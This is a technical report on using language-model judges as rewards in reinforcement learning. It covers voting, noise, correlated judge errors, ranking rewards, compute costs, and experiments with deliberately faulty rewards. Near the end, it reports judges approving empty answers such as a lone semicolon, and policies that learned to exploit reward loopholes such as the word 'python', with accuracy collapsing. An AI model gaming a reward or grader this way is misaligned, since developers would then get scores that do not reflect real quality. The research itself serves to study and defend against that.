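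A developer can't tell from average accuracy alone whether voting will help. Suppose a judge is right in 95% of calls on half the questions and in 30% on the other half. Its single-call accuracy is 62.5%, but voting over enough calls would lower its accuracy to 50%. Another judge might be right in 55% of calls on 70% of the questions and in 15% on the rest. Its single-call accuracy is only 43%, but voting over enough calls would raise its accuracy to 70%. To predict the effect, a developer needs repeated calls on individual questions with known answers.

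Voting also has no effect when a model repeats the same mistake every time. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which tested models on the US law-school entrance exam, GPT-5 answered 97.4% of 77 questions correctly whether it used one sample or a majority vote of five. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but their few errors usually appeared in all five samples. Methods that use disagreement as a warning sign also miss such errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites earlier research in which consistency-based detectors did worse than chance at finding them.

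Majority voting improves accuracy when most individual judgments are right. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's summary-checking test, the majority vote of three runs was more accurate than the best single run for two of the three judges.

The share of votes is a safer training reward than the majority result because making more calls doesn't magnify the judge's error. Suppose again that the judge picks the better of two answers in 40% of calls. If each answer's reward is its share of the votes, the better answer gets 0.4 on average and the worse one 0.6. More calls make these shares more precise but leave the average gap at 0.2 in favor of the worse answer. If the majority winner gets 1 and the loser 0, the average gap is also 0.2 with one call, but it grows to 0.5 with 11 calls and 0.85 with 51.

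## Varying the prompt and the judge model: errors that repeats share

Repeating the same call can't remove an error caused by the layout of an answer or the wording of the grading instructions, because every call shares it. Reducing the error requires changing the input or the judge between calls.

### The same travel plan in different words

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* measures how much a score moves when the answer's presentation changes but its content and the judge's instructions don't. The answers are travel plans for groups whose members want different things, such as a photographer who likes quiet spots and a companion who can't hike. The researchers made 55 versions of each of 60 plans, which were of good, medium or poor quality and written for groups of two to eight travelers. Some versions discuss the travelers in a different order, some paraphrase the text, and some turn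 prose into lists, but all keep the same places, times, prices and satisfied requirements. Three judges scored every version once from 1 to 10 at temperature 0, and scored each original plan five times.

The table shows average variances for eight travelers' good and medium plans. Each version got only one score, so the variance across versions includes the noise of a single call. The last column subtracts that noise.

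| Judge | Variance over exact repeats | Variance over versions | Added by presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.90 | 1.27 | 0.37 |

Gemini gave identical scores on every exact repeat, but its scores for versions of the same plan had a standard deviation of 1.25 points. Changing only the order of the travelers moved one of its scores from 3.5 to 5.5. An SNR test that repeats identical calls would count all of this variation as real differences between answers.

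For the three judges together, the paper reports that the variance over versions is 2.6 times the variance over repeats. Subtracting the repeat variance leaves a variance due to presentation that is about 1.6 times the repeat variance. The DeepSeek figures are rough because they rest on five repeats per plan. For medium plans alone, DeepSeek's two variances were almost equal.

With eight travelers and all three quality levels included, the variance was 0.93 when cause and effect were reversed in the description of a trade-off, 0.52 when only spacing, bullets and emphasis changed, and 0.34 for exact repeats.

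Rollouts in a GRPO group are worded differently, so each gets its own presentation error. Neither subtracting the group's mean score nor calling the judge again on the same text removes these errors. A developer could average the scores of several rewordings of each rollout, but another model would have to write them without changing the content.

### The chance of a correct advantage sign

The paper's formula for the chance of a correct advantage sign, applied earlier to a large group, also accounts for group size. An answer's noisy gap from the group mean is its true gap plus its own error, minus the group's average error. The answer's own error makes up 1/G of that average in a group of G answers, which reduces the error variance of the gap from σ² to σ²(1 − 1/G). For an answer whose true quality is one standard deviation from the mean, and independent, normally distributed errors,

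P(correct sign) = Φ(SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

The paper defines its SNR as a ratio of variances, so its version of the formula has a square root in the numerator. In groups of eight, the probability of getting the correct sign is 86% at an SNR of 1 and 98% at an SNR of 2. An answer half a standard deviation from the mean gets the correct sign 70% of the time at an SNR of 1.

An error tied to an answer's wording is part of the judge's bias, because it is the same on every call. It can still count as noise in the formula if it varies at random from answer to answer. If the true qualities of a group of plans had a standard deviation of 1.25 points, Gemini's presentation errors would give an SNR of 1, and about one in seven typical answers would get the wrong sign.

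The paper says that real errors are correlated across answers to the same prompt and that this lowers the effective signal-to-noise ratio. Whether it does depends on the kind of correlation, because an error that affects every answer in the group equally cancels out.

### Estimating each traveler's satisfaction separately

To score a plan for a group, a judge has to estimate how well the plan suits each traveler and decide how much each traveler counts. The paper models the result as

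score = Σ (wᵢ + ηᵢ)(uᵢ + δᵢ) + ε

where uᵢ is traveler i's true satisfaction, wᵢ is the intended weight, δᵢ and ηᵢ are the judge's errors in each, and ε is any remaining error. If the three kinds of error are independent and average zero, and the δᵢ are also independent of one another, the variance of the score has three main terms:

variance = Σ wᵢ²σ²(δᵢ) + Var(Σ ηᵢuᵢ) + σ²(ε)

These are the variances from estimating satisfaction, weighting the travelers, and everything else. A small additional term accounts for the product of the estimation and weighting errors.

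Weighting errors matter only when some travelers are happier than others. The weights add up to 1, so raising one lowers the rest, and this leaves the score unchanged if everyone is equally satisfied. When all n weights vary by the same amount, the weighting term equals

n²/(n − 1) × σ²(η) × (variance of satisfaction across travelers)

In one plan, five travelers had satisfaction scores of 8, 8, 1, 2 and 6, with a variance of 8.8. If each traveler's weight had a standard deviation of 0.05, the weighting alone would give the plan's score a standard deviation of 0.37 points. If the travelers' scores were 6, 6, 4, 4 and 5, that standard deviation would be 0.11 points.

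The paper's proposed method, DECOMPR, scores each traveler's satisfaction separately and combines the scores with weights fixed before the judge receives any plan. A traveler with many strict requirements gets a larger weight. In the paper's example, three travelers have satisfaction levels of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80 and weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The plan's reward is 0.55, compared with 0.72 under equal weights, because the traveler with the largest weight is also the least satisfied.

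The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with GRPO on 6,000 requests, using four of the scoring methods below, and tested it on 650 new requests. The variances are for Gemini's scores of good and medium plans for eight travelers.

| Scoring method | Variance over versions | Group utility after training | Group fairness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 1.57 | 6.50 | 46.4 |
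| Five quality dimensions, fixed weights | 0.82 | 6.31 | 46.6 |
| Yes-or-no checklist | 2.22 | 6.28 | 46.2 |
| Separate satisfaction scores, judge's weights | 0.96 | not trained | not trained |
| Separate satisfaction scores, equal weights | 0.72 | not trained | not trained |
| DECOMPR | 0.75 | 7.07 | 49.8 |
| Policy before GRPO | – | 6.17 | 48.1 |

DECOMPR produced the best policy and was the only reward that improved both measures, but lower variance may not be the reason. A reward that scored five quality dimensions had about half the variance of a single overall score, yet it produced a slightly less useful policy. DECOMPR also checks many facts with tools and code and explicitly favors travelers who are hard to satisfy, and both features could reduce bias as well as noise.

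The weighting errors that motivate the method are also small on average. When Gemini chose the weights, changes in them explained only 5.3% of the score variance for eight travelers. Most of the improvement over a single overall score came from estimating satisfaction separately.

Fixed weights stop the variation but can still be wrong, and if they are, they are wrong in the same way for every plan. The judge's average weights over many calls can also be wrong.

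### Averaging over prompts

The wording of the grading instructions also shifts scores. A developer who always uses one prompt can't distinguish this shift from the rest of the judge's bias. If the developer switches among several equivalent prompts, the shift changes with the prompt and averaging can reduce it. With m prompts and c calls per prompt, the variance of an answer's average score is

variance = σ²(prompt) / m + σ²(noise) / (m × c)

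Suppose the prompt shift has a variance of 0.6 and the noise a variance of 0.4. Eight calls can then give very different results:

| Use of eight calls | Variance of the average |
|---|---|
| One prompt, eight calls | 0.65 |
| Two prompts, four calls each | 0.35 |
| Eight prompts, one call each | 0.125 |

Every answer in a group should get the same set of prompts, or a harsh prompt would lower only some of the scores. Using eight prompts costs more than sampling one prompt eight times if the provider charges for a repeated input only once, as it did in Lail and Markham's test. It is cheaper to use one prompt per training step and change it between steps, so that the shift each prompt causes in the scores becomes noise that averages out over training.

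Yagubyan tested a second, equivalent prompt on ten questions, with 20 calls for each combination of judge and prompt. The majority verdict changed in 25% of cases, or 5 of 20 if each pairing of a judge with a question counts as one case. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. A majority of 20 calls is fairly stable, so the prompt probably caused most of the changes. However, when the verdicts on a question are split almost evenly, the majority can change on any re-run.

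Changing the judge had a similar effect. Taking each judge's verdict as the majority of 50 calls, the two judges agreed on 76% of the 29 questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. These questions have no answer key, so the judges could agree and both be wrong. The results show that prompts and judge models have effects that remain after many repeated calls, but they don't show how much averaging over several prompts or judges improves accuracy.

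### When several sources share an error

Averaging over prompts or judges helps less when their errors are correlated. Suppose k sources each have an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Their sum has k variance terms of σ² and k(k − 1) covariance terms of rσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the mean:

variance of the mean = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/k)

The part multiplied by r remains however many sources there are. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.4, the variance is σ² × (0.4 + 0.6/9), or 0.47σ². Nine independent judges would bring it down to 0.11σ². The number of independent judges that would give the same variance is

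effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

which is 9/4.2, or about 2.1, in this case.

| Correlation of errors | 3 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The formula also applies to repeated calls. In the prompt example, 60% of the error variance comes from the prompt, so the errors of eight calls with one prompt have a correlation of 0.6, and the calls count as about 1.5 independent votes.

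### Nine judges, about two votes

Measuring r requires items with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, a dataset in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their majority label counted as correct. The judges were nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

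The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which gives 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6, and five judges already gave 1.96.

The raw counts show the same pattern. If the judges had erred independently at their actual error rates, all nine would have been right on about 29 pairs and all nine wrong on almost none. Instead, all nine were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. They gave the same label on 319 pairs, and that label was wrong 9% of the time.

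Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench. The last column below gives the estimated accuracy of a majority vote if the judges had the same individual error patterns but made their errors independently.

| Test set | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
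| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with its best judge understates the panel's usefulness, because picking the best judge requires knowing the correct answers. On MNLI, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the majority vote gained 4.5 points over a judge picked at random.

Judges' errors may be correlated simply because some items are hard. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed about equally. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty as measured by human disagreement explains little of it. Items could still be hard for language models in ways that human disagreement doesn't capture.

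Another objection is that the human majority isn't always right about an ambiguous pair. The judges may also use "contradiction" more broadly than the human labelers did, since that label accounted for about half of the mistakes on pairs that all nine judges got wrong. But the effective number of votes was even lower on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers. A shared misreading of the criterion also harms a reward as much as a shared mistake does.

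Using judges from different companies lowered the average correlation only slightly, from 0.44 for judges from the same company to 0.39. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 left the nine judges' effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. These results don't rule out a benefit from averaging over prompts, because all nine judges used the same prompt in each run and Kohli didn't combine votes from different prompts.

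Agreement between judges can be more trustworthy on narrower tasks. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had six judges from three companies check whether cited sources were relevant and supported the claims attached to them. The judges were unanimous on 870 of 1,248 decisions, and a human reviewer confirmed all 870, although examining the judges' decisions may have made the reviewer more likely to confirm them. In a separate comparison of eight judges, Leung and colleagues found that judges with similar accuracy differed in how often they wrongly accepted or rejected a citation. Averaging the scores of judges that accept too often and judges that reject too often can partly cancel their errors.

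### Correcting for shared errors

A rule for combining votes could improve on a plain majority by giving less weight to judges that repeat one another's mistakes. Kohli tried several rules. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. A small gain was to be expected, because the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%, so their weights were nearly equal. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's pattern of errors without an answer key, did worse than a plain majority on MNLI but gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI. The AlphaNLI gain was the best stable result and closed about 11% of the gap to independent voting. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority on AlphaNLI.

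Kohli's results support the claim that the weighting methods tested do not overcome the correlation, but not the paper's broader conclusion that no weighting scheme can. Giving all the weight to the best single judge would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 41% on RewardBench and 33% on AlphaNLI. A developer with a few hundred human-labeled examples may therefore gain more by choosing one judge carefully than by adding eight others.

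In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to model the shared errors directly. Their method, which needs no human labels, estimates hidden factors that explain why judges' scores rise and fall together. It assumes that the factor with the strongest shared influence is quality and that the others are distractions, such as a preference for long answers. It then combines the scores according to how strongly each judge reflects the quality factor.

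The tests used 11 to 20 small judges, each with up to 14 billion parameters. On six datasets with numerical scores, the method reduced the error by 5% to 33% compared with plain averaging. The paper's headline reduction of 26.8% is relative to majority voting on one dataset. On six datasets with two possible labels, a version designed for such data beat averaging on all six, by 1 to 13 percentage points. The version designed for numerical scores did worse than averaging on three of these six.

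The method also reduced false approvals of some answers that contain no solution. The false approval rate for a lone semicolon fell from 44% with majority voting to zero, and the rate for the phrase "Thought process:" fell from 67% to zero. For the other four strings tested, the rate was still between 37% and 50%.

The main risk is that the strongest factor the judges share may not be quality. If most judges strongly prefer long answers, the method could measure length instead of quality and give more weight to the judges that prefer length most. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human grades to identify the factor that reflects quality when this is a concern.

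Gupta and Joshi note that neither study tested its methods inside reinforcement learning, and they list the interaction between correlated errors and group size as an open problem. DECOMPR was tested in training, but it combines one judge's estimates for different travelers rather than scores from several judges. A correction like CARE would be harder to use in training because it learns the shared factors from a fixed set of answers. The policy's answers keep changing, so a factor that was minor at the start could later become the strongest.

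## Voting inside training runs, and what it costs

A judge that picks better answers on a benchmark doesn't necessarily train a better policy. The published evidence for DeepSeek-GRM, a prominent judge designed for voting, comes only from benchmarks. Liu, Wang and colleagues built it on Gemma 2, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters (*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, 2025). For each question, the judge writes its own grading principles, then a critique that applies them, and then a score from 1 to 10 for every answer.

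The software votes by sampling several of these outputs, shuffling the answers each time, and adding up each answer's scores. A sum of k scores is k times their mean, so it ranks the answers in the same order as the mean, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the factor k.

Some sampled judge outputs rest on poor principles or a faulty critique, so Liu and colleagues train a second model to predict whether an output ranks the best answer first. They count only the votes from the half of the outputs that this model rates highest. The table gives average accuracy on benchmarks where the judge must pick the best answer.

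| Judge | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, all votes | 67.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, filtered votes | – | 72.0% | 72.8% |
| Pairwise judge on the same base model | 67.0% | 67.6% | – |

Eight filtered votes work better than 32 unfiltered ones. Filtering can do this because it changes which judgments count. It can therefore reduce bias as well as noise, but it can also introduce new biases.

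Plain voting improves less on DeepSeek-GRM's most likely output than on single samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5. The model scored 69.9% when it always wrote its most likely output. Eight unfiltered votes add 0.7 points to that score, and 32 add 1.1. Ties don't inflate these gains much, because the benchmark code breaks them at random instead of counting them as errors.

Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning in this work to train the judge, not a policy. They leave using the judge as a reward in online training to future work, and they say the computation it requires is an obstacle to doing so on a large scale.

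### Rewards from rankings

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, tested voting in policy training. Their judges reason before they compare two answers, which makes the probability of the final verdict a poor guide to how close the comparison was. In a related judge that rated single answers, 88% of these probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Wang and colleagues therefore ignore the probabilities and count wins, in one of two ways:

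- **All pairs:** The judge compares every pair of rollouts in a group of eight. A rollout's reward is 0.1 times its number of wins.
- **Anchors:** A fixed model writes eight reference answers, called anchors, before training. The judge compares each rollout with each anchor, and the reward is again 0.1 times the number of wins.

The running example shows why several opponents help. Suppose a noise-free judge compares the answers of quality 5, 6, 7 and 8 with a single reference answer of quality 6.5. The rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so training treats the 7 and the 8 as equally good. If the judge instead compares the four answers with one another, they win 0, 1, 2 and 3 times, which gives the same advantages as perfect scores. But win counts depend only on the order of the answers, not on how far apart they are, so answers of quality 5, 5.1, 5.2 and 8 would get the same advantages.

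Comparing all pairs among eight rollouts takes 28 judge calls, while comparing each rollout with eight anchors takes 64. Wang and colleagues present anchors as the more efficient method, but for a group of eight, anchors use fewer calls only if there are three or fewer of them. Eight anchors do use fewer calls for large groups, such as 64 rollouts, where they take 512 calls and comparing all pairs takes 2,016.

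Voting repeats each comparison eight times and takes the majority, which raises the calls per prompt to 224 for all pairs and 512 for anchors. The answers' positions are random, so voting also reduces the effect of any preference the judge has for one position. An odd number of votes would have been better, because two evenly matched answers split eight votes 4–4 about 27% of the time, and the anchor algorithm counts a tie as a win for the rollout.

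Verdicts on pairs can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In the all-pairs runs with voting, the software removes cycles by accepting the most one-sided results first and discarding any later result that contradicts them. This produces a complete ranking, so the eight rollouts always get rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7. Without the separate reward for correct formatting, their advantages always run from −1.53 to +1.53, even if all eight answers are equally good.

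### What eight votes added

The main experiments trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on 7,500 prompts. The table shows the runs in which the policy reasoned before answering and the reward model also had 8 billion parameters. Language models grade the answers in AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, while MATH-500 and MMLU-Redux (a set of knowledge questions) have answer keys.

| Reward | Calls per prompt | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 | Training hours |
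|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model that outputs a number | 8 | 33.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 | 8.2 |
| Judge's verdict probability | 8 | 35.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 | 10.5 |
| All pairs, one vote | 28 | 38.7 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 | 13.2 |
| All pairs, eight votes | 224 | 40.0 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 47.4 | 15.2 |
| Anchors, one vote | 64 | 39.4 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 | 10.6 |
| Anchors, eight votes | 512 | 41.3 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 | 11.8 |

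Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a smaller judge, with a Qwen policy and with policies that answered without reasoning. They trained 12 pairs of policies that differed in the number of votes, and tested each policy on five benchmarks. Eight votes raised 56 of the 60 scores, and the average gain over all 60 was 1.2 points. They give no error bars, and one point on MATH-500 is only five problems, so the consistency of the gains is more convincing than any single result. The average gain was 1.8 points on MMLU-Redux and 1.2 on MATH-500, so voting did more than make the policies' answers more attractive to another judge.

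The all-pairs results are harder to interpret because the runs with eight votes also removed cycles. In a separate test with the 8B judge, skipping cycle removal lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.9 points, more than the 1.3-point difference between eight votes and one in the table. The anchor runs are a cleaner test because they don't include cycle removal, and they also gained 1.2 points on average.

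Even with "one vote" per comparison, each rollout receives seven or eight judge calls because it takes part in that many comparisons. Voting raises the number to 56 or 64. Averaging over the original seven or eight probably already removes most of the noise that averaging can remove, so a reward that starts from a single call might gain more from voting.

### Repeating a comparison or changing the opponent

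In another test, closer to that case, Wang and colleagues took the simpler reward, which compares each rollout with one reference answer, and repeated the comparison until it used as many judge calls as the ranking methods. The ranking methods use 28 and 64 calls, so the match can't be exact for both. These runs used the 3B judge.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
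| One opponent, one call | 31.4 | 50.2 | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| One opponent, majority of repeated calls | 32.8 | 52.1 | 52.8 | 45.2 |
| One opponent, mean probability over repeated calls | 30.1 | 51.4 | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| All pairs, one vote | 36.4 | 55.6 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| Anchors, one vote | 35.8 | 56.8 | 55.0 | 46.4 |

Taking the majority vote over repeated calls gained about 1 point on average over a single call. Using the calls to compare the rollout with different opponents gained 3.3 points with all pairs and 3.8 with anchors. Repeated calls make the result of one comparison more reliable, while each new opponent adds a different comparison.

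Averaging the probabilities did worse than a majority vote on all four benchmarks, and worse than a single call on two, which is surprising because an average should contain less noise. This may be because averaging leaves tiny differences between rollouts of similar quality, which GRPO's division then magnifies. The drop of more than four points on MMLU-Redux may also reflect how much individual runs vary.

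Adding opponents (anchors) also has diminishing returns. Eight or 16 anchors gave most of the benefit, and with 256 the results leveled off or declined slightly. Wang and colleagues suspect that so many anchors from one model are too similar to add information.

Varied calls also beat repeated ones in *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), where judges had to find the first mistake in a mathematical solution. The solutions had 7.6 steps on average, so checking each step in its own call took about as much compute as grading the whole solution eight times and taking a majority vote. QwQ-32B's F1 score, which combines missed mistakes and false alarms, was 74.5 with one grading, 76.8 with eight votes and 79.3 with a separate call per step. Combining the two methods raised it to 82.0 but took roughly eight times the compute of either alone. This was a benchmark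 test, with no policy training.

### Eight times the calls, 11% to 15% more hours

In the Llama runs with the 8B judge, voting multiplied the number of judge calls by eight but lengthened training by only 15% for all pairs and 11% for anchors. Eight GPUs each ran a copy of the judge, and scoring overlapped with the policy's updates. Replacing a reward model that outputs a number with a judge that writes its reasoning added 2.3 hours, more than voting did.

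Training with anchors took 2.6 hours less than training with all pairs and one vote, even though it needed more than twice as many judge calls. Waiting might explain the difference, because the judge can compare a rollout with the anchors as soon as that rollout is finished, but comparing two rollouts requires both. Writing the anchors in advance doesn't explain it, since the all-pairs method has no anchors to write. Wang and colleagues report that the ranking computation takes about 0.5 milliseconds per batch, which is far too short to include the time the judge takes to generate its responses.

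Measuring the cost in hours also understates it for a developer who pays per call. One pass through the 7,500 prompts with eight anchors takes 480,000 judge calls with one vote and 3.84 million with eight votes. Wang and colleagues reserved their judge GPUs for the whole run, so the extra votes may have used time when the GPUs would otherwise have been idle. Writing the anchors took about another hour on 16 GPUs.

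### Noise that more opponents do not remove

Each comparison in RRC is a new judge call, so the noise in judging a rollout differs each time. A method with fewer judge calls would score the rollout once and compare that score with many others. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this case as part of a method for training judges. The judge scores each of two answers n times, and the training reward depends on whether each score for one answer is on the correct side of the other answer's average. The "opponents" are therefore n scorings of one rival answer.

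The noise in a single score has variance σ², and the noise in the rival's average has variance σ²/n. The difference between them has variance

σ² + σ²/n = σ²(1 + 1/n)

If the noise is normally distributed and the expected scores differ by Δ, the better answer comes out ahead with probability

P(correct order) = Φ(Δ / (σ√(1 + 1/n)))

Adding opponent scores reduces only the second term. The table applies the formula to two answers one point apart, with a noise standard deviation of 1, and compares the result with averaging both sides.

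| n | One score against the mean of n | Mean of n against the mean of n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 2 | 79% | 84% |
| 4 | 81% | 92% |
| 8 | 83% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 100% |

Two calls for each answer are as accurate as one call for the first answer and unlimited calls for the second.

GRPO with one call per rollout has the same limitation, because it compares each single score with the group's average. A larger group makes that average more precise but doesn't reduce the noise in each rollout's own score. A larger group also gives the update more rollouts to average over, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between more judge calls per rollout and more rollouts.

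### The best number of calls for a fixed budget

The following calculation combines the 1/k rule for averaging with a simple cost model. It does not come from any of the papers discussed here.

Let R be the cost of one rollout, including the cost of training on it, and C the cost of one judge call. With k calls per rollout, a budget B pays for B / (R + kC) rollouts. The variance of a rollout's reward is σ²(answers) + σ²(noise)/k. Averaging the update over all the rollouts divides this by the number of rollouts, so the variance of the update is proportional to

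(σ²(answers) + σ²(noise)/k) × (R + kC) / B

Multiplying this out gives two terms that depend on k. One is kCσ²(answers), which grows with k because extra calls leave less money for rollouts. The other is Rσ²(noise)/k, which shrinks as averaging removes noise. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

k = (σ(noise) / σ(answers)) × √(R/C) = (1/SNR) × √(R/C)

Suppose the SNR is 0.5 and a rollout costs four times as much as a judge call. Then k = 2 × 2 = 4. In units where σ²(answers) and C are both 1, σ²(noise) and R are both 4. Variance times cost is (1 + 4) × (4 + 1) = 25 with one call per rollout and (1 + 1) × (4 + 4) = 16 with four. Four calls per rollout therefore reach the same precision for 36% less money.

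If the SNR is 1 and a rollout costs the same as a call, k = 1. The table shows the cost of reaching a given precision in both cases, relative to one call per rollout.

| Calls per rollout | SNR 0.5, rollout costs 4 calls | SNR 1, rollout costs 1 call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 72% | 113% |
| 4 | 64% | 156% |
| 8 | 72% | 253% |
| 16 | 100% | 452% |

In the first case, a developer who makes two or eight calls instead of four still saves 28%, but one who makes sixteen saves nothing. In the second case, even a second call wastes money.

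By the same formula, a second judge call is worthwhile when a rollout takes more compute than 2 × SNR² judge calls. That threshold is about 3.3 calls for the running example, which has an SNR of 1.29, and about 15 for the ENEM essays, which have an SNR of 2.7.

The calculation assumes that noise is independent across calls, and any shared noise lowers the best k. It covers only the precision of the update, not the judge's bias.

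It also leaves out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. If all groups were large and had the same SNR, this division would rescale the whole update without changing the best k. In practice, the division makes extra calls useless for groups of equally good answers.

Finally, the calculation assumes that money not spent on voting would go to more rollouts. If the update is already precise enough, neither more rollouts nor more judge calls will help much. Wang and colleagues did not test whether spending the extra 1.2 hours of their anchor run on more rollouts would have worked as well as voting.

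The closest experiment on this trade-off tested answer selection rather than training. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, judges that reasoned at length chose from eight answers to each mathematics, science or coding problem, while models that output a score directly chose from 64. With similar total computation, the reasoning judges' choices were 4.3 to 6.6 points more accurate. But the judges differed in bias as well as noise, and GRPO learns from all the sampled answers, not just the one judged best.

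### What changes the cost of a call

Judges that reason at length take much longer to run. Jiang and colleagues' 8B judge, which writes short judgments, processed 100 samples in 28 seconds. Three 7B judges that reason at length took 171 to 260 seconds, although those timings come from a different paper. At the same SNR, a judge that takes nine times as long per call should get a third as many calls per rollout.

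The extra reasoning is worthwhile only if it raises the SNR or reduces bias, and it doesn't always do either. On Jiang and colleagues' benchmarks, the short judge averaged 73.1%, while the three long-reasoning judges, which were trained differently, averaged 58% to 62%. Five votes raised the short judge's average to 75.6%. At about 28 seconds per vote, five votes would take about 142 seconds, less than a single run of any of the long-reasoning judges.

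The policy's own reasoning instead lowers the ratio of judging compute to generation compute. In RRC, the policy could reason at length before answering, but the judge saw only the final answer. Judging such a rollout takes little compute compared with generating it, which favors more judge calls.

Later calls cost less than the first if the judge's reading of the input is shared between them. In Lail and Markham's test, each extra sample cost about 0.57 times as much as a full call. The remaining 0.43 is incurred once per rollout, so it is a fixed cost like R. With an SNR of 0.5 and a rollout that costs as much as four full calls, sharing raises the best number of calls from four to six and the saving over one call from 36% to 48%. With an SNR of 1 and a rollout that costs the same as one full call, two calls become slightly better than one.

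Repeated calls can also share other work. Jiang and colleagues generate the grading criteria for each training example once and reuse them throughout the judge's training, which saves a lot of time.

Parallel calls save time but not computation. Liu and colleagues expect that sampling eight judgments at once would add little delay. But one slow call can delay a whole group, because GRPO can't compute any advantage in the group until it has all the rewards. If 1% of calls are slow, a group that needs 64 calls has a 47% chance of waiting for at least one slow call, and a group that needs 512 has a 99% chance.

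While the trainer waits for the judge, its idle GPUs can waste more GPU time than the judging uses. If the policy trains on 32 GPUs and the judge runs on eight, each minute of waiting wastes four times as much GPU time as the judge uses. Overlapping the two jobs, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids much of the waiting, but the policy then learns from rollouts from a slightly older version of itself.

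With this overlap, extra calls add almost no time to the run as long as the judge finishes before the trainer needs the scores. Beyond that point, each additional vote delays the whole run. A developer whose judge GPUs would otherwise be idle can therefore use more calls than the formula gives, unless those GPUs could be generating rollouts instead.

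## Random and learnable reward errors in controlled training runs

Voting can change a judge's bias as well as its noise, so runs that differ only in the number of votes don't show how much harm comes from bias and how much from noise. Several research groups separate the two by taking a task that a program can grade perfectly and adding errors of a known kind and rate to its grades. They train on the faulty rewards, then use the original grader to measure how often the policy is right.

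The reward in these experiments is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A false positive gives a wrong answer a reward of 1, and a false negative gives a correct answer a reward of 0. Either error can be random, meaning its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, or learnable, meaning it depends on a feature of the answer that the policy can produce or avoid.

### An arithmetic task with a perfect checker

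In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used DAPO, a GRPO variant that filters out groups with identical rewards. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new problems, with four answers per problem. The table gives accuracy on 500 further problems.

| Errors in the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
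|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random: accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random: rejects 20% of correct answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Random: rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Learnable: rejects correct answers that use a certain formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Learnable: accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
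| Learnable: accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Learnable: accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

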